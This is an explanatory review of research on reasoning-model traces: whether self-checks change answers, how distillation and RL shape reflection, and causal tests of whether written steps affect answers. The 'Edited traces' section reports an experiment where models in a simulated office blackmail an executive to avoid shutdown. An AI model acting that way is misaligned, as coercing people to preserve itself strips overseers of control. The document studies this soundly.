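Models trained on long traces often keep writing after they have reached an answer. They recalculate it, try another method or announce that they should double-check. Chen, Tu and colleagues called such passages "pseudo aha moments". Comparing the answers before and after each check is one way to find out whether the checks achieve anything.

### Classifying reflections by their effect

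A candidate answer is any value the model proposes in its trace as the answer to the question. The text between two successive candidates is a reflection. A reflection is corrective if the answer goes from wrong to right, confirmatory if the answer stays the same, and harmful if it goes from right to wrong. A reflection can also replace one wrong answer with another.

Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:25, and the question is how many minutes the journey takes. The correct answer is 225.

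| Invented trace | Candidate answer | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| "From 9:40 to 13:40 is 240 minutes." | None | |
| "The train arrives 15 minutes before that, so the journey takes 255 minutes." | 255 (wrong) | |
| "Wait, let me check. 240 + 15 = 255." | 255 (wrong) | Confirmatory |
| "But an earlier arrival means a shorter journey, so 240 − 15 = 225." | 225 (right) | Corrective |
| "Counting up from 9:40, 20 + 180 + 25 = 225." | 225 (right) | Confirmatory |
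| "Hmm, I may have counted the first 20 minutes twice, so it is 205." | 205 (wrong) | Harmful |

The 240 is not a candidate answer because the model doesn't give it as the length of the journey. Counting up from 9:40 could have exposed the mistake, but repeating 240 + 15 could not. Both checks still get the same label because neither changed the answer.

### How often reflection changes the answer

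*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) classified reflections this way in eight reasoning models. Four were trained with RL (MiMo-7B-RL, gpt-oss-20b, Magistral-Small-2506 and DeepSeek-R1-0528) and four by distillation (Qwen3-8B and three models trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1 models). Each model generated 3,427 traces on problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, OlympiadBench and MATH-500.

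gpt-oss-120b found the candidates by reading each trace and listing the lines that stated an answer or left only a trivial last step. A program then compared each candidate with the correct answer. Human annotators accepted 94% of the 426 candidates in a sample of 100 traces. They reviewed only the lines the model had listed, so it is unclear how many candidates the model missed.

More than 90% of the reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first candidate answers.

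The 2% figure sounds worse than it is, because most reflections follow a correct answer and have nothing to correct. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 90% of problems and every trace contains five candidates. A perfect checker would correct each wrong first answer immediately and then confirm the new answer three times. Only 2.5% of all reflections would be corrective, because they would make up a quarter of the reflections on a tenth of the problems.

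The share of wrong first answers that end up right is more informative. The last column below divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong, so it subtracts any right answers that reflection changed to wrong ones.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Final answer | Net share of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
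| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 85.2% | 90.8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 33.8% | 35.4% | 2% |

On MATH-500, reflection appears to correct a good part of the errors. Some of these corrections may be artefacts, since about 6% of the extracted candidates were faulty, and an intermediate result mistaken for an answer would look like an error that the model later fixed. On AIME 2025, reflection clearly failed to correct mistakes. Two thirds of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's first answers were wrong, and its traces contained about three candidates each, so roughly 30% of its reflections would have been corrective if it had fixed every wrong first answer. On AIME 2024, the same model's final answers were slightly less accurate than its first ones (52.1%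 compared with 53.3%).

Most of the models also reflected more when they had fewer mistakes to correct. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025.

Models may confirm their answers so often because they are lenient towards their own work. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) changed only the checking model and kept the candidate solutions, prompt and decision rule fixed. A solver accepted its own derivations as sound about ten times as often as an independent checker accepted them.

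Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* that the checks DeepSeek-R1 made after its first answer fixed only five wrong answers, all of them formatting errors. Checks by QwQ fixed none and changed three correct answers to wrong ones. The researchers then took 62 wrong answers that the two models had failed to fix, cut each trace after the first wrong answer, and prompted the model to explain the cause of the error and adjust its strategy. This corrected 43 of them. The models evidently could solve many of these problems, but the test included only wrong answers, so it does not show how often the same prompt would make a model abandon a correct one.

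### What students learn from traces with more reflection

Training on reflective traces raises accuracy, which is puzzling if reflection rarely corrects anything. Kang, Deng and colleagues investigated this with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the correct answer appeared as a candidate more than six times. They made six versions of each trace, cut at the first through sixth candidate answers, and had the model that wrote the trace add a final answer to each. They trimmed the six resulting training sets to 28 million tokens each. The number of problems covered fell from 6,754 in the set cut at the first candidate to 3,405 in the set cut at the sixth.

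They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. With Qwen3-8B's traces, models trained on traces with six candidate answers scored an average of 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one. First answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later reflection for 0.3. Reflection contributed more with DeepSeek-R1's traces, accounting for 1.15 points of a 3.8-point gain.

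A simple identity separates the two sources of accuracy. Let $a_1$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong first answers that end up right, and $h$ the share of right first answers that end up wrong. Then

$$a_{\text{final}} = a_1 + (1-a_1)\,r - a_1 h$$

With $a_1$ = 0.60, $r$ = 0.08 and $h$ = 0.01, final accuracy is 62.6%. If training raises $a_1$ to 0.64 without changing $r$ or $h$, final accuracy rises to 66.2%, although the student is no better at correcting itself.

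Kang, Deng and colleagues suggest that first answers improve because reflective traces show several ways to solve the same problem. In the train example, the trace would include both the subtraction from 240 and the count up from 9:40. The SFT loss treats tokens before and after the first candidate alike, so a student can start a new problem with a method that the teacher used as a check. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. Even the traces cut at the first candidate had correct answers, so almost all of the extra reflections were confirmatory and gave students little chance to learn correction.

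A second experiment addressed that gap. For about 6,000 problems, the researchers collected one Qwen3-8B trace with at least one corrective reflection and another in which every candidate answer was right. They built five training sets in which the share of corrective traces ranged from 0% to 100%. After training, the probability that a right candidate followed a wrong one was between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend in either. Accuracy also hardly varied. The models may have learned so little from the corrective traces because the corrective passage is a small part of a long trace, and the loss also trains them to write the wrong answer that comes before it.

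RL did little to improve self-correction in this study. Compared with the SFT model it started from, MiroMind-M1-RL-7B gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from reflection. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. The four RL-trained models also mostly confirmed their answers when they reflected, so this behavior is not limited to SFT models.

### Students that abandon a correct answer

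Harmful reflection can become common when distillation goes badly wrong. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing et al., 2026) used RL to create teachers that kept their own accuracy but were bad to learn from. The reward favoured correct answers and text to which a small model would assign a low probability. When these teachers were distilled into Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B, accuracy on fairly hard mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 21.5% for Qwen and from 41.3% to 16.5% for Gemma.

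Zhan and colleagues examined problems that the students had solved by majority vote before distillation but failed afterwards. In some traces, the student reached the correct answer, wrote something like "Wait, let me verify" and switched to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same point in the student's text, it kept the correct answer 89% to 95% of the time. The researchers conclude that distillation had made the student unstable, since the teacher could settle on the right answer from the same text. Comparing the student with its own version from before distillation would have been more direct, because the teacher is also larger than the student.

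These students are a poor guide to ordinary distillation. The teachers were designed to do damage, the method used the teachers' token probabilities as well as their text, and the researchers do not report how often a student abandoned a correct answer. In the same experiments, SFT with an ordinary teacher raised Gemma's accuracy to 48.5% and lowered Qwen's to 46.0%. The study shows that a student can learn to recheck without learning when to stop, but it does not show that this usually happens.

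### How earlier errors bias later attempts

A model that decides to start again still has its failed attempt in the input. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how such attempts affect 11 models on eight sets of tasks. They gave each model a problem with no draft, one wrong draft or two wrong drafts, and told it to verify any draft before writing its own solution. The results below are for the Game of 24.

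| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3% | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 32.9% | 23.3% |
| Nemotron-7B | 75.4% | 46.0% | 34.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.7% | 15.6% | 8.5% |

On competition mathematics, most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points, while GPT-5 and the Gemini models lost much less. Every column uses the same problems, so the losses cannot be due to wrong drafts occurring mainly on hard problems.

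Attempts written after a wrong draft also resembled it more than attempts written without one. To measure this, the researchers wrote each Game of 24 expression as a tree, with numbers at the tips and operations at the branches, and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. With the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, a wrong draft might be (6 + 2) × 4 − 3 = 29. Changing two operations gives (6 − 2) × 4 + 3 = 19, which is still wrong, while the solution 6 × 4 × (3 − 2) has a different structure.

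Labelling the draft as wrong did not remove the effect. In responses where the model itself had correctly rejected the draft, the Nemotron models recovered much of the loss and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. Cheng and colleagues name trace distillation as one kind of training that might have helped the Nemotron models, and the difference does not suggest that distilled models are especially vulnerable.

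SFT can also teach a model to discard a wrong draft. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on traces that either accepted a correct draft, or rejected a wrong one and solved the problem from the beginning without mentioning it. With one wrong draft, accuracy on a set of AIME 2024 problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%. The original model scored 51.9% with no draft. But the trained model made less use of correct drafts. Starting over may be easier to imitate than the varied corrections in Kang, Deng and colleagues' experiment.

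The drafts came from a fixed set of models and appeared in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues expect failed branches within a long trace to have a similar effect but leave testing this to future work. If they are right, a wrong first answer makes the next attempt harder, even when the model has identified the mistake.

### Longer traces with less backtracking

More text does not necessarily mean more reflection. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on problems about the physics of particles and fields, using RL for one copy and SFT on correct traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B for another. The starting model was already a distilled reasoner, so the study compares two ways of training it further.

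The researchers sampled 100 attempts at each of 80 problems. They counted backtracking by searching for 13 text patterns that match phrases such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake", leaving out vaguer words such as "Hmm".

| | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| Tokens per trace | 7,148 | 7,136 | 8,361 |
| Backtracks per trace | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
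| Backtracks, correct answers | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Backtracks, wrong answers | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

After SFT, the traces were 17% longer but had 40% fewer backtracks, so the model backtracked about half as often per token. Woodward and colleagues attribute the extra length to the teacher's verbosity and conclude that SFT overrode more of the model's self-correction habits than RL did. Accuracy on problems adapted from research papers rose from 19.1% to only 19.5% with SFT, compared with 25.0% with RL.

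The SFT model was still the most accurate on the kind of problem it was trained on, so either it didn't need the lost backtracking there or something else replaced it. It may also have learned other phrases for changing its approach that the 13 patterns missed. The researchers interpret the RL model's extra backtracking on correct answers as productive self-correction, but that model also solved more problems than before. If the newly solved problems were harder, their traces would contain more backtracking even if the model backtracked as much as before on each problem.

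### What confirmation and earlier corrections contribute

A check that finds nothing wrong can still be worth making. Kang, Deng and colleagues tested the effect of skipping later checks by stopping Qwen3-8B at the first candidate answer detected in its reasoning. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. A developer may accept that loss to reduce costs, but it increases the number of wrong answers by about a quarter.

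Comparing candidates also misses every correction that a model makes before its first answer. If the trace about the train had changed 240 + 15 to 240 − 15 before stating a result, it would have had one correct candidate and no visible correction. On hard problems, most of the text comes before the first candidate, so there is plenty of room for such corrections. The evidence about them is mixed:

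- *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) used GPT-5 to label rechecks of intermediate results in Qwen3-8B's traces. About 85% to 95% only confirmed the earlier result.
- d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million traces and found that changes of strategy partway through were rare, did not become more frequent with training and seldom improved accuracy.
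- Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes, which are small models that predict the eventual answer from a model's internal activity. In DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the predicted answer shifted substantially, which suggests that it reflected real uncertainty.

These findings are compatible, because a model can be truly uncertain and still fail to improve its answer. A more direct test is to plant an error and see whether the model recovers. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) places false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the trace. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses partly corrupted solutions and finds that training a model to verify solutions makes it better at recovering from errors in its own reasoning. The next section describes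 causal tests of single steps, which extend this approach to steps that are not wrong.

### Why counting "wait" is a poor test

Researchers often measure reflection by counting how often a particular word appears. *From Emergence to Control* (2025), for example, uses "wait" because it is frequent and clearly associated with reflection. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) points out that the word can introduce a check or a new approach, but neither has to change the answer.

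The count of "wait" also depends heavily on the text a model was trained on. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou et al., 2026) traced the word through 120 models and training checkpoints. In 18 RL runs that started from base models without "wait", accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. Of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, however, 13 acquired it. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, so a count of "wait" would make it look unreflective.

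In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on 512 traces full of "wait" and then applied GRPO. The model stopped writing "wait", while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. How often a fixed model writes the word also depends on the sampling settings. One RL-trained version of OLMo-3 wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at the standard setting and 76.5 times when the researchers made sampling less random.

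The word does carry some information. Kou and colleagues gave the same OLMo-3 model partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error. It wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of cases with an error and 25.4% of cases without one. Before RL, the rates were 47.1% and 19.9%. But if one step in ten contained an error, the higher rates would still mean that only about a quarter of the "waits" followed one:

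$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.737}{0.1 \times 0.737 + 0.9 \times 0.254} \approx 0.24$$

Replacing the word count with a model judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 according to whether each revised earlier work. By the experts' labels, weighted to represent all the traces, the revision rate rose from 1.3% before RL to 15.9% after. One model judge's labels showed a similar rise, but another's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%.

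## Whether the written steps affect the answer

Reading a trace does not reveal which steps the model used. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could pick out the steps that other models needed to reach their answers. It was right at most 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Researchers therefore change the trace to see whether the answer changes too.

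### Validity and influence

A step is valid if it is true and follows from what came before. It influences the answer if changing it would change the model's answer. A step can have either property without the other. Suppose a model is asked how much rice 6 people need if a recipe for 4 people uses 300 g. The correct answer is 450 g. In each invented case below, a researcher changes one number in the trace before the model answers.

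| | The trace influences the answer | The trace does not influence the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | "300 ÷ 4 = 75, so each person needs 75 g." The model answers 450. With 80 in place of 75, it answers 480. | "300 ÷ 4 = 75, so each person needs 75 g." The model answers 450. With 80 in place of 75, it still answers 450. |
| Invalid trace | "Two more people need 200 g more." The model answers 500. With 100 in place of 200, it answers 400. | "300 ÷ 4 = 70, so each person needs 70 g." The model answers 450. With 80 in place of 70, it still answers 450. |

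Both mismatches occur in real models. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered the numbers in the early part of a trace but left a later, correct check in place. In one case the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer, and in another it used the check and gave the right one. The arithmetic models that Puduppully and colleagues trained on shuffled text show the opposite mismatch, because they relied on numbers in a block that no reader could follow.

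A trace can influence the answer and still be unfaithful if it leaves out the reason for that answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) told R1-Distill-Qwen-14B that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they chose a trace that ended in that answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from progressively longer opening portions of the trace. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer.

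### How the tests work

Most experiments use one of four interventions:

1. Truncation keeps only the beginning of the trace, adds a phrase such as "So the answer is" and records what the model answers. The researcher repeats this with longer beginnings.
2. Deletion removes one step and keeps all the others.
3. Alteration changes a detail in one step, usually a number.
4. Isolation keeps the question and a single step, and discards the rest of the trace.

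A step is necessary if deleting or altering it, with everything else left in place, changes the answer. Isolating a step tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that it can lead the model to the answer without the other steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) defines a trace's necessity as the share of its steps whose deletion changes the answer, and its sufficiency as the share that recover the answer alone. For example, if a trace has six steps, two of which change the answer when deleted individually and one of which recovers it alone, its necessity is 33% and its sufficiency is 17%.

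High sufficiency is hard to interpret, because the question stays in the prompt. A model that can answer the question unaided will pass the isolation test with any step, including an irrelevant one.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues test sufficiency differently. They keep the earlier steps but alter the numbers in them, so that these steps give less support to the original answer. Let $C$ be the earlier steps, $s$ the step under test, and $C'$ and $s'$ their altered versions. If $P$ is the probability of the model's original answer when it has to answer immediately after the step, the step's score is

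$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(C,s) - P(C,s')\big| + \big|P(C',s) - P(C',s')\big|\Big)$$

The True-Thinking Score (TTS) averages how much altering a step changes the probability of the answer in two conditions, with the earlier steps intact and with them altered. Suppose the step is a check. With the earlier steps intact, the probability is 0.98 with the original check and 0.96 with an altered one. With the earlier steps altered, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.10. The score is (0.02 + 0.60) / 2, or 0.31. A necessity test alone would measure only the 0.02 difference, so the check would look almost useless.

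Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn truncation into a single number, the Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). For a trace of $T$ tokens, let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after reading only the first $k$ tokens. Then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

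A Bernoulli distribution describes a yes-or-no event, here whether the model gives that answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\text{JS}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, at most 1. Suppose the probability of the final answer is 0.1 for the first 80% of the trace and 0.9 after that. The divergence is 0.53 in the first part and 0 in the second, so CIR is 0.42. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is 0.

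CIR also depends on where in the trace the model reaches its answer. If the same model reached its answer after 20% of the trace and used the rest to confirm it, CIR would be only 0.11, even though the answer depended just as much on the written steps.

### Four studies with conflicting results

Basu and Chakraborty compared models with different training, as did Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues. Two other papers also make this comparison. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that distilled models rely on their traces more than other models do. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found no causal benefit from distillation but a clear one from RL.

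| Study | Intervention | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Ask for the answer before, during and after the trace | Multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic and science | The answer changed in 65% of cases for distilled models, 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for RL-trained models |
| Fu and colleagues | Replace the trace with a random one, or suggest a wrong answer | Arithmetic, mathematics and logic | Ideal causal structure on 3 of 6 tasks for each distilled model, 3 of 6 for an instruction-tuned model and 5 of 6 for QwQ-32B |
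| Basu and Chakraborty | Delete one sentence, or keep only one | Sentiment, topics, arithmetic and three sets of exam-style questions | Necessity of 74–88% on five of six tasks for OpenAI's o4-mini |
| Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues | Truncate the trace | 40 generated puzzles and algorithmic tasks | CIR fell on 19 tasks after RL alone, but rose when SFT came first |

### Distilled models and their traces

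Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested three models DeepSeek distilled from R1, three instruction-tuned models, and two RL-trained models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. The distilled models often corrected a wrong initial answer, and their confidence in the final answer tended to jump near the end of the trace. The RL-trained models changed their answers less often, but a larger share of their changes were improvements than in the instruction-tuned models.

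Part of the difference comes from how uncertain the distilled models were at the start. If a model initially spreads its probability evenly over four options, its first choice will match its final answer only by chance, so its answer will change in about 75% of cases. The 65% figure therefore partly reflects how badly distilled models answer without a trace. That is still a kind of dependence on the trace, and it agrees with the medical audit, in which distillation lowered the student's initial confidence in its eventual answer.

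Fu and colleagues instead define an ideal structure as one in which a random trace significantly lowers accuracy, but adding a sentence such as "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong, has no significant effect. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, each met both conditions on three of six tasks.

The distilled models rarely ignored what they had written. Across three distilled models and six tasks, replacing the text had a significant effect in 17 of 18 cases. In all nine cases that fell short of the ideal, the wrong suggestion had swayed the model. Fu and colleagues' results therefore agree with Lewis-Lim and colleagues' that distilled models use their traces, and they also show that something outside the trace can sway these models.

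Even on suggestibility, the count of ideal tasks does not show that the suggestion lowered accuracy more for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (5.3% on average) than for the distilled model (2.5%). The count also depends on sample size. For a smaller Qwen model, an effect of 3.8% counted as absent on a test with 204 questions, while an effect of 3.1% counted as present on a test with 600.

The design can also miss indirect effects. Reasoning models write a long trace and then a short solution, and Fu and colleagues randomised each separately. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on three-digit multiplication fell from 99.0% to 65.2% with a random solution, but only to 98.8% with a random long trace. The long trace may have determined what the model wrote in the solution, but the experiment could not detect this because it held the solution fixed.

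### Whether RL makes the steps matter

Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems. The number of tasks with the ideal structure rose from one to four because the wrong suggestion no longer had a significant effect on three more tasks. The average effect of replacing the trace fell from 61.2% to 58.7%, so the model did not come to depend more on its steps. On six-digit addition, which was not part of the training, the effect of the suggestion grew.

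Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models and attribute high necessity to RL. For example, GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% when classifying film reviews and 8.8% on GSM8K, while o4-mini had about 88% on both. But two of the three models they call RL-trained are R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek trained with SFT alone. These two models had a necessity of 36% to 40% on the reviews and more than 91% on GSM8K. If the measurements are sound, they are evidence that the written steps affect distilled models' answers.

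Basu and Chakraborty also class Grok-4's reasoning mode, which has a necessity of 1.4% on the reviews, as not trained with RL. xAI has not disclosed the training method, and Basu and Chakraborty inferred it from the model's behaviour. This makes the comparison circular, because the training method was supposed to explain that behaviour.

The remaining RL-trained model, o4-mini, has implausible scores. Given a review and one of its own steps, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, though guessing between the two possible verdicts would have matched about half the time. The scoring program probably failed to find an answer in many responses, and counting those as changed answers would inflate necessity as well. Correcting an earlier parsing error lowered Claude Opus's necessity on one task from 73% to 3.5%. The distilled models' GSM8K results are also somewhat suspect, because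 the models recovered their answers from the problem and one step only about 6% of the time.

In the more controlled experiment, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on one task at a time, such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small Sudoku. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On one puzzle, a Llama model's trace shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

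The researchers also trained copies of the model to answer without a trace. They compared the results using CIR and readability, which is whether another model gives the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question. The copies trained without a trace did about 5 percentage points better on tasks where both scores were low. Training with a trace raised accuracy by 18 points on tasks where either score was high. The small model had evidently learned to solve many of the tasks without writing anything useful.

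They then took eight tasks with scores near zero and fine-tuned the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini before RL. The loss covered the traces but not the final answers.

| Expert traces used for SFT | CIR after RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | about 0.3 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | higher with more traces |
| 64 or 512 | about 0.4 | up to about 0.63 |

This is direct evidence that imitation can make written steps matter more. However, the researchers had asked o3-mini for clear intermediate steps that a student could learn from, so the traces were unlike R1's long explorations. Adding CIR to the RL reward also raised CIR, without expert traces, and left accuracy about the same.

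### What could reconcile the findings

The difficulty of the task explains much of the disagreement. A model is less likely to depend on its trace if it can find the answer without one. When Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues applied RL to the hardest level of MATH, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. RL therefore does not always lower CIR, which fell mainly on tasks where accuracy improved by less than 50 points.

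The models also differed in size and earlier training. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues began with small instruction-tuned models and allowed them 1,024 tokens of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger and had SFT on long traces before its later RL. Differences between "RL-trained" and "distilled" models can therefore come from size, earlier SFT or the choice of training problems.

One conflict is harder to explain this way, because both groups trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics. CIR rose in one experiment, but in the other the effect of a random trace on MATH problems fell from 90.2% to 72.9%. The interventions may explain the conflict, since truncation leaves the model with too little text, whereas replacement gives it misleading text. RL could make a model both more dependent on its own reasoning and better at ignoring reasoning that isn't its own.

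These results are evidence against the idea that distilled students generally ignore their traces. That description fits some small models trained with RL alone on easy tasks much better. But a model's answer can depend on the trace as a whole even if many individual steps have no effect.

### Redundant steps

A step can look unnecessary because the trace contains another route to the same answer. Suppose the rice trace reads "300 ÷ 4 = 75, and 75 × 6 = 450. Also, 6 is one and a half times 4, and 300 × 1.5 = 450." Deleting any one step leaves a complete route to the answer, so each step's necessity is zero even if the model used both routes.

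Basu and Chakraborty reply that redundancy cannot explain very low necessity. They argue that if a trace has $k$ independent routes, necessity is at most $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes. But that inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, and in the rice trace, two routes are enough to bring necessity to zero.

Nikankin and colleagues avoid this problem by deleting steps cumulatively. They used only mathematics problems that a model usually failed without its trace, and truncated each trace at the first point where it supported the correct answer. They then kept deleting steps as long as at least four of five sampled answers stayed correct and the remaining text was not too improbable. The average share of steps left ranged from 18% to 31% across five models, three of them distilled from R1. Deleting steps in random order left 22% to 33%. The order made little difference,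 so many steps were probably interchangeable.

The True-Thinking Score should detect some redundant steps, but most steps still score very low. On MATH, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% of those from Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less. On AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored above 0.3. Zhao, Sun and colleagues call low-scoring steps "decorative".

Many of these low-scoring steps may be essential, because the score depends on the answer the model is forced to give immediately after each one. *Thought Anchors* (2025) points out that if the model always writes a necessary sentence late in the trace, answers forced before that sentence will be wrong whatever the earlier steps contain. In a ten-step calculation, changing the second step may not change the probability of the final answer at that point, since the model cannot yet work it out. This would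 explain why later steps tend to score higher and why most low-scoring steps are intermediate calculations.

A pruning experiment gives better evidence that some of the written steps are unnecessary. When Zhao, Sun and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces, the model kept most of its accuracy. Its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead.

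### Edited traces

An edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's response to it may be weak evidence of how it uses an intact one. Macar and colleagues tested this objection in a simulated office where models sometimes blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the trace. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point in the trace had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

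The objection is weaker for mathematics, which supplies much of the evidence about distilled models. In the blackmail scenario, the models continued as before after 24.5% of handwritten insertions and 11.4% of insertions they had generated themselves. On MATH problems, the figures were 9.2% and 32.3%. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

Macar and colleagues propose resampling instead. The researcher removes a sentence, has the model write the rest of the trace many times, and compares the resulting answers with those from traces that kept the sentence. Every continuation is the model's own text, and the model can finish its working before it answers. The model may write the deleted idea again a few lines later, so they repeat the removal until the idea no longer reappears. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared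 after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision, while statements that formed a plan had a larger effect.

Resampling is expensive, at 100 continuations per sentence in this experiment. None of the four comparisons of training methods used it.

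## When imitation produces reasoning that transfers

The charge of pseudo reasoning often rests on a general argument about imitation:

1. SFT rewards a student only for likeness to a trace.
2. A student can achieve that likeness through surface features, such as typical wording or a fixed rule that held in every training example.
3. Surface features fail on new problems.
4. So SFT produces pseudo reasoning, in the sense of text that looks like reasoning but lacks the ability to transfer to new problems.

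The first premise is correct, since the SFT loss depends only on the probabilities of the target tokens. But the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true, because the second is only that a student *can* rely on surface features. A student that had learned to solve the problems would also predict the traces well. Supporting the conclusion therefore requires evidence that SFT usually leads students to rely on surface features instead.

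### Cards and street directions

The best-known evidence comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, then changed the rule for each task and stated the new rule in the test prompt. In the card game GeneralPoints, the model combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task V-IRL, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

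Suppose the cards are an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king. Under the training rule, the king counts as 10, and 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24. Under the new rule, the king counts as 13, so the same formula gives 33, and a correct solution is (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24.

The researchers first trained the model with SFT, then continued with either SFT or RL, with the same amount of computation for each. The table shows accuracy under the new rule. For navigation, accuracy is the share of single steps that are correct.

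| Task | After initial SFT | After further SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown in an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown in images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT also did worse than RL when only the cards' appearance changed. After training on black cards, accuracy on red cards fell from 23.6% to 13.7% with SFT and rose to 41.2% with RL.

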